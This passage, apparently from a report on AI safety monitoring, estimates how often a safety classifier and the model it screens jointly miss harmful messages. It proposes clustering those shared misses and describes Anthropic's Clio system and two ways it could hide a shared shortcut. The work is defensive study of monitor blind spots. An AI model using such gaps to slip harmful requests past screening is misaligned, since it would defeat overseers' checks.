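Collecting enough joint misses from real use takes a large sample and a lot of labeling. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and both systems miss 16.2% of the harmful ones, as in the earlier example of deployment with a shared shortcut. The builder would need a random sample of about 300,000 messages to get 50 joint misses, and someone would have to label every message that both systems let through.

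She could cluster those messages first and have people label a few from each cluster. If 100 of the 300 messages in a cluster are harmful, a sample of ten has a 98% chance of including at least one. If only five are harmful, the chance is about 16%. The method would therefore work best when the missed requests are concentrated in a few clusters, and would often fail if they were scattered among ordinary questions about accounting or chemistry.

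No published study appears to have clustered the misses that a safety classifier shares with the model it screens. The closest published practice is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's system for analysing conversations with its Claude models. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private information. Clio then embeds and clusters the summaries, and a language model describes each cluster. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in the team's example.

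Clio is meant to find problems that nobody has anticipated. Anthropic has used it to identify patterns in what its safety classifiers flag too often or too rarely. Those patterns describe the classifiers' errors, but they don't show how often Claude failed on the same conversations.

Clio's design could also hide a shared shortcut in two ways. If the summarising model has the same shortcut, it might describe the request about obscuring haircuts as an ordinary question about valuing assets. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or users to protect privacy, so an analyst could miss a harmful pattern that only a handful of people had discovered.
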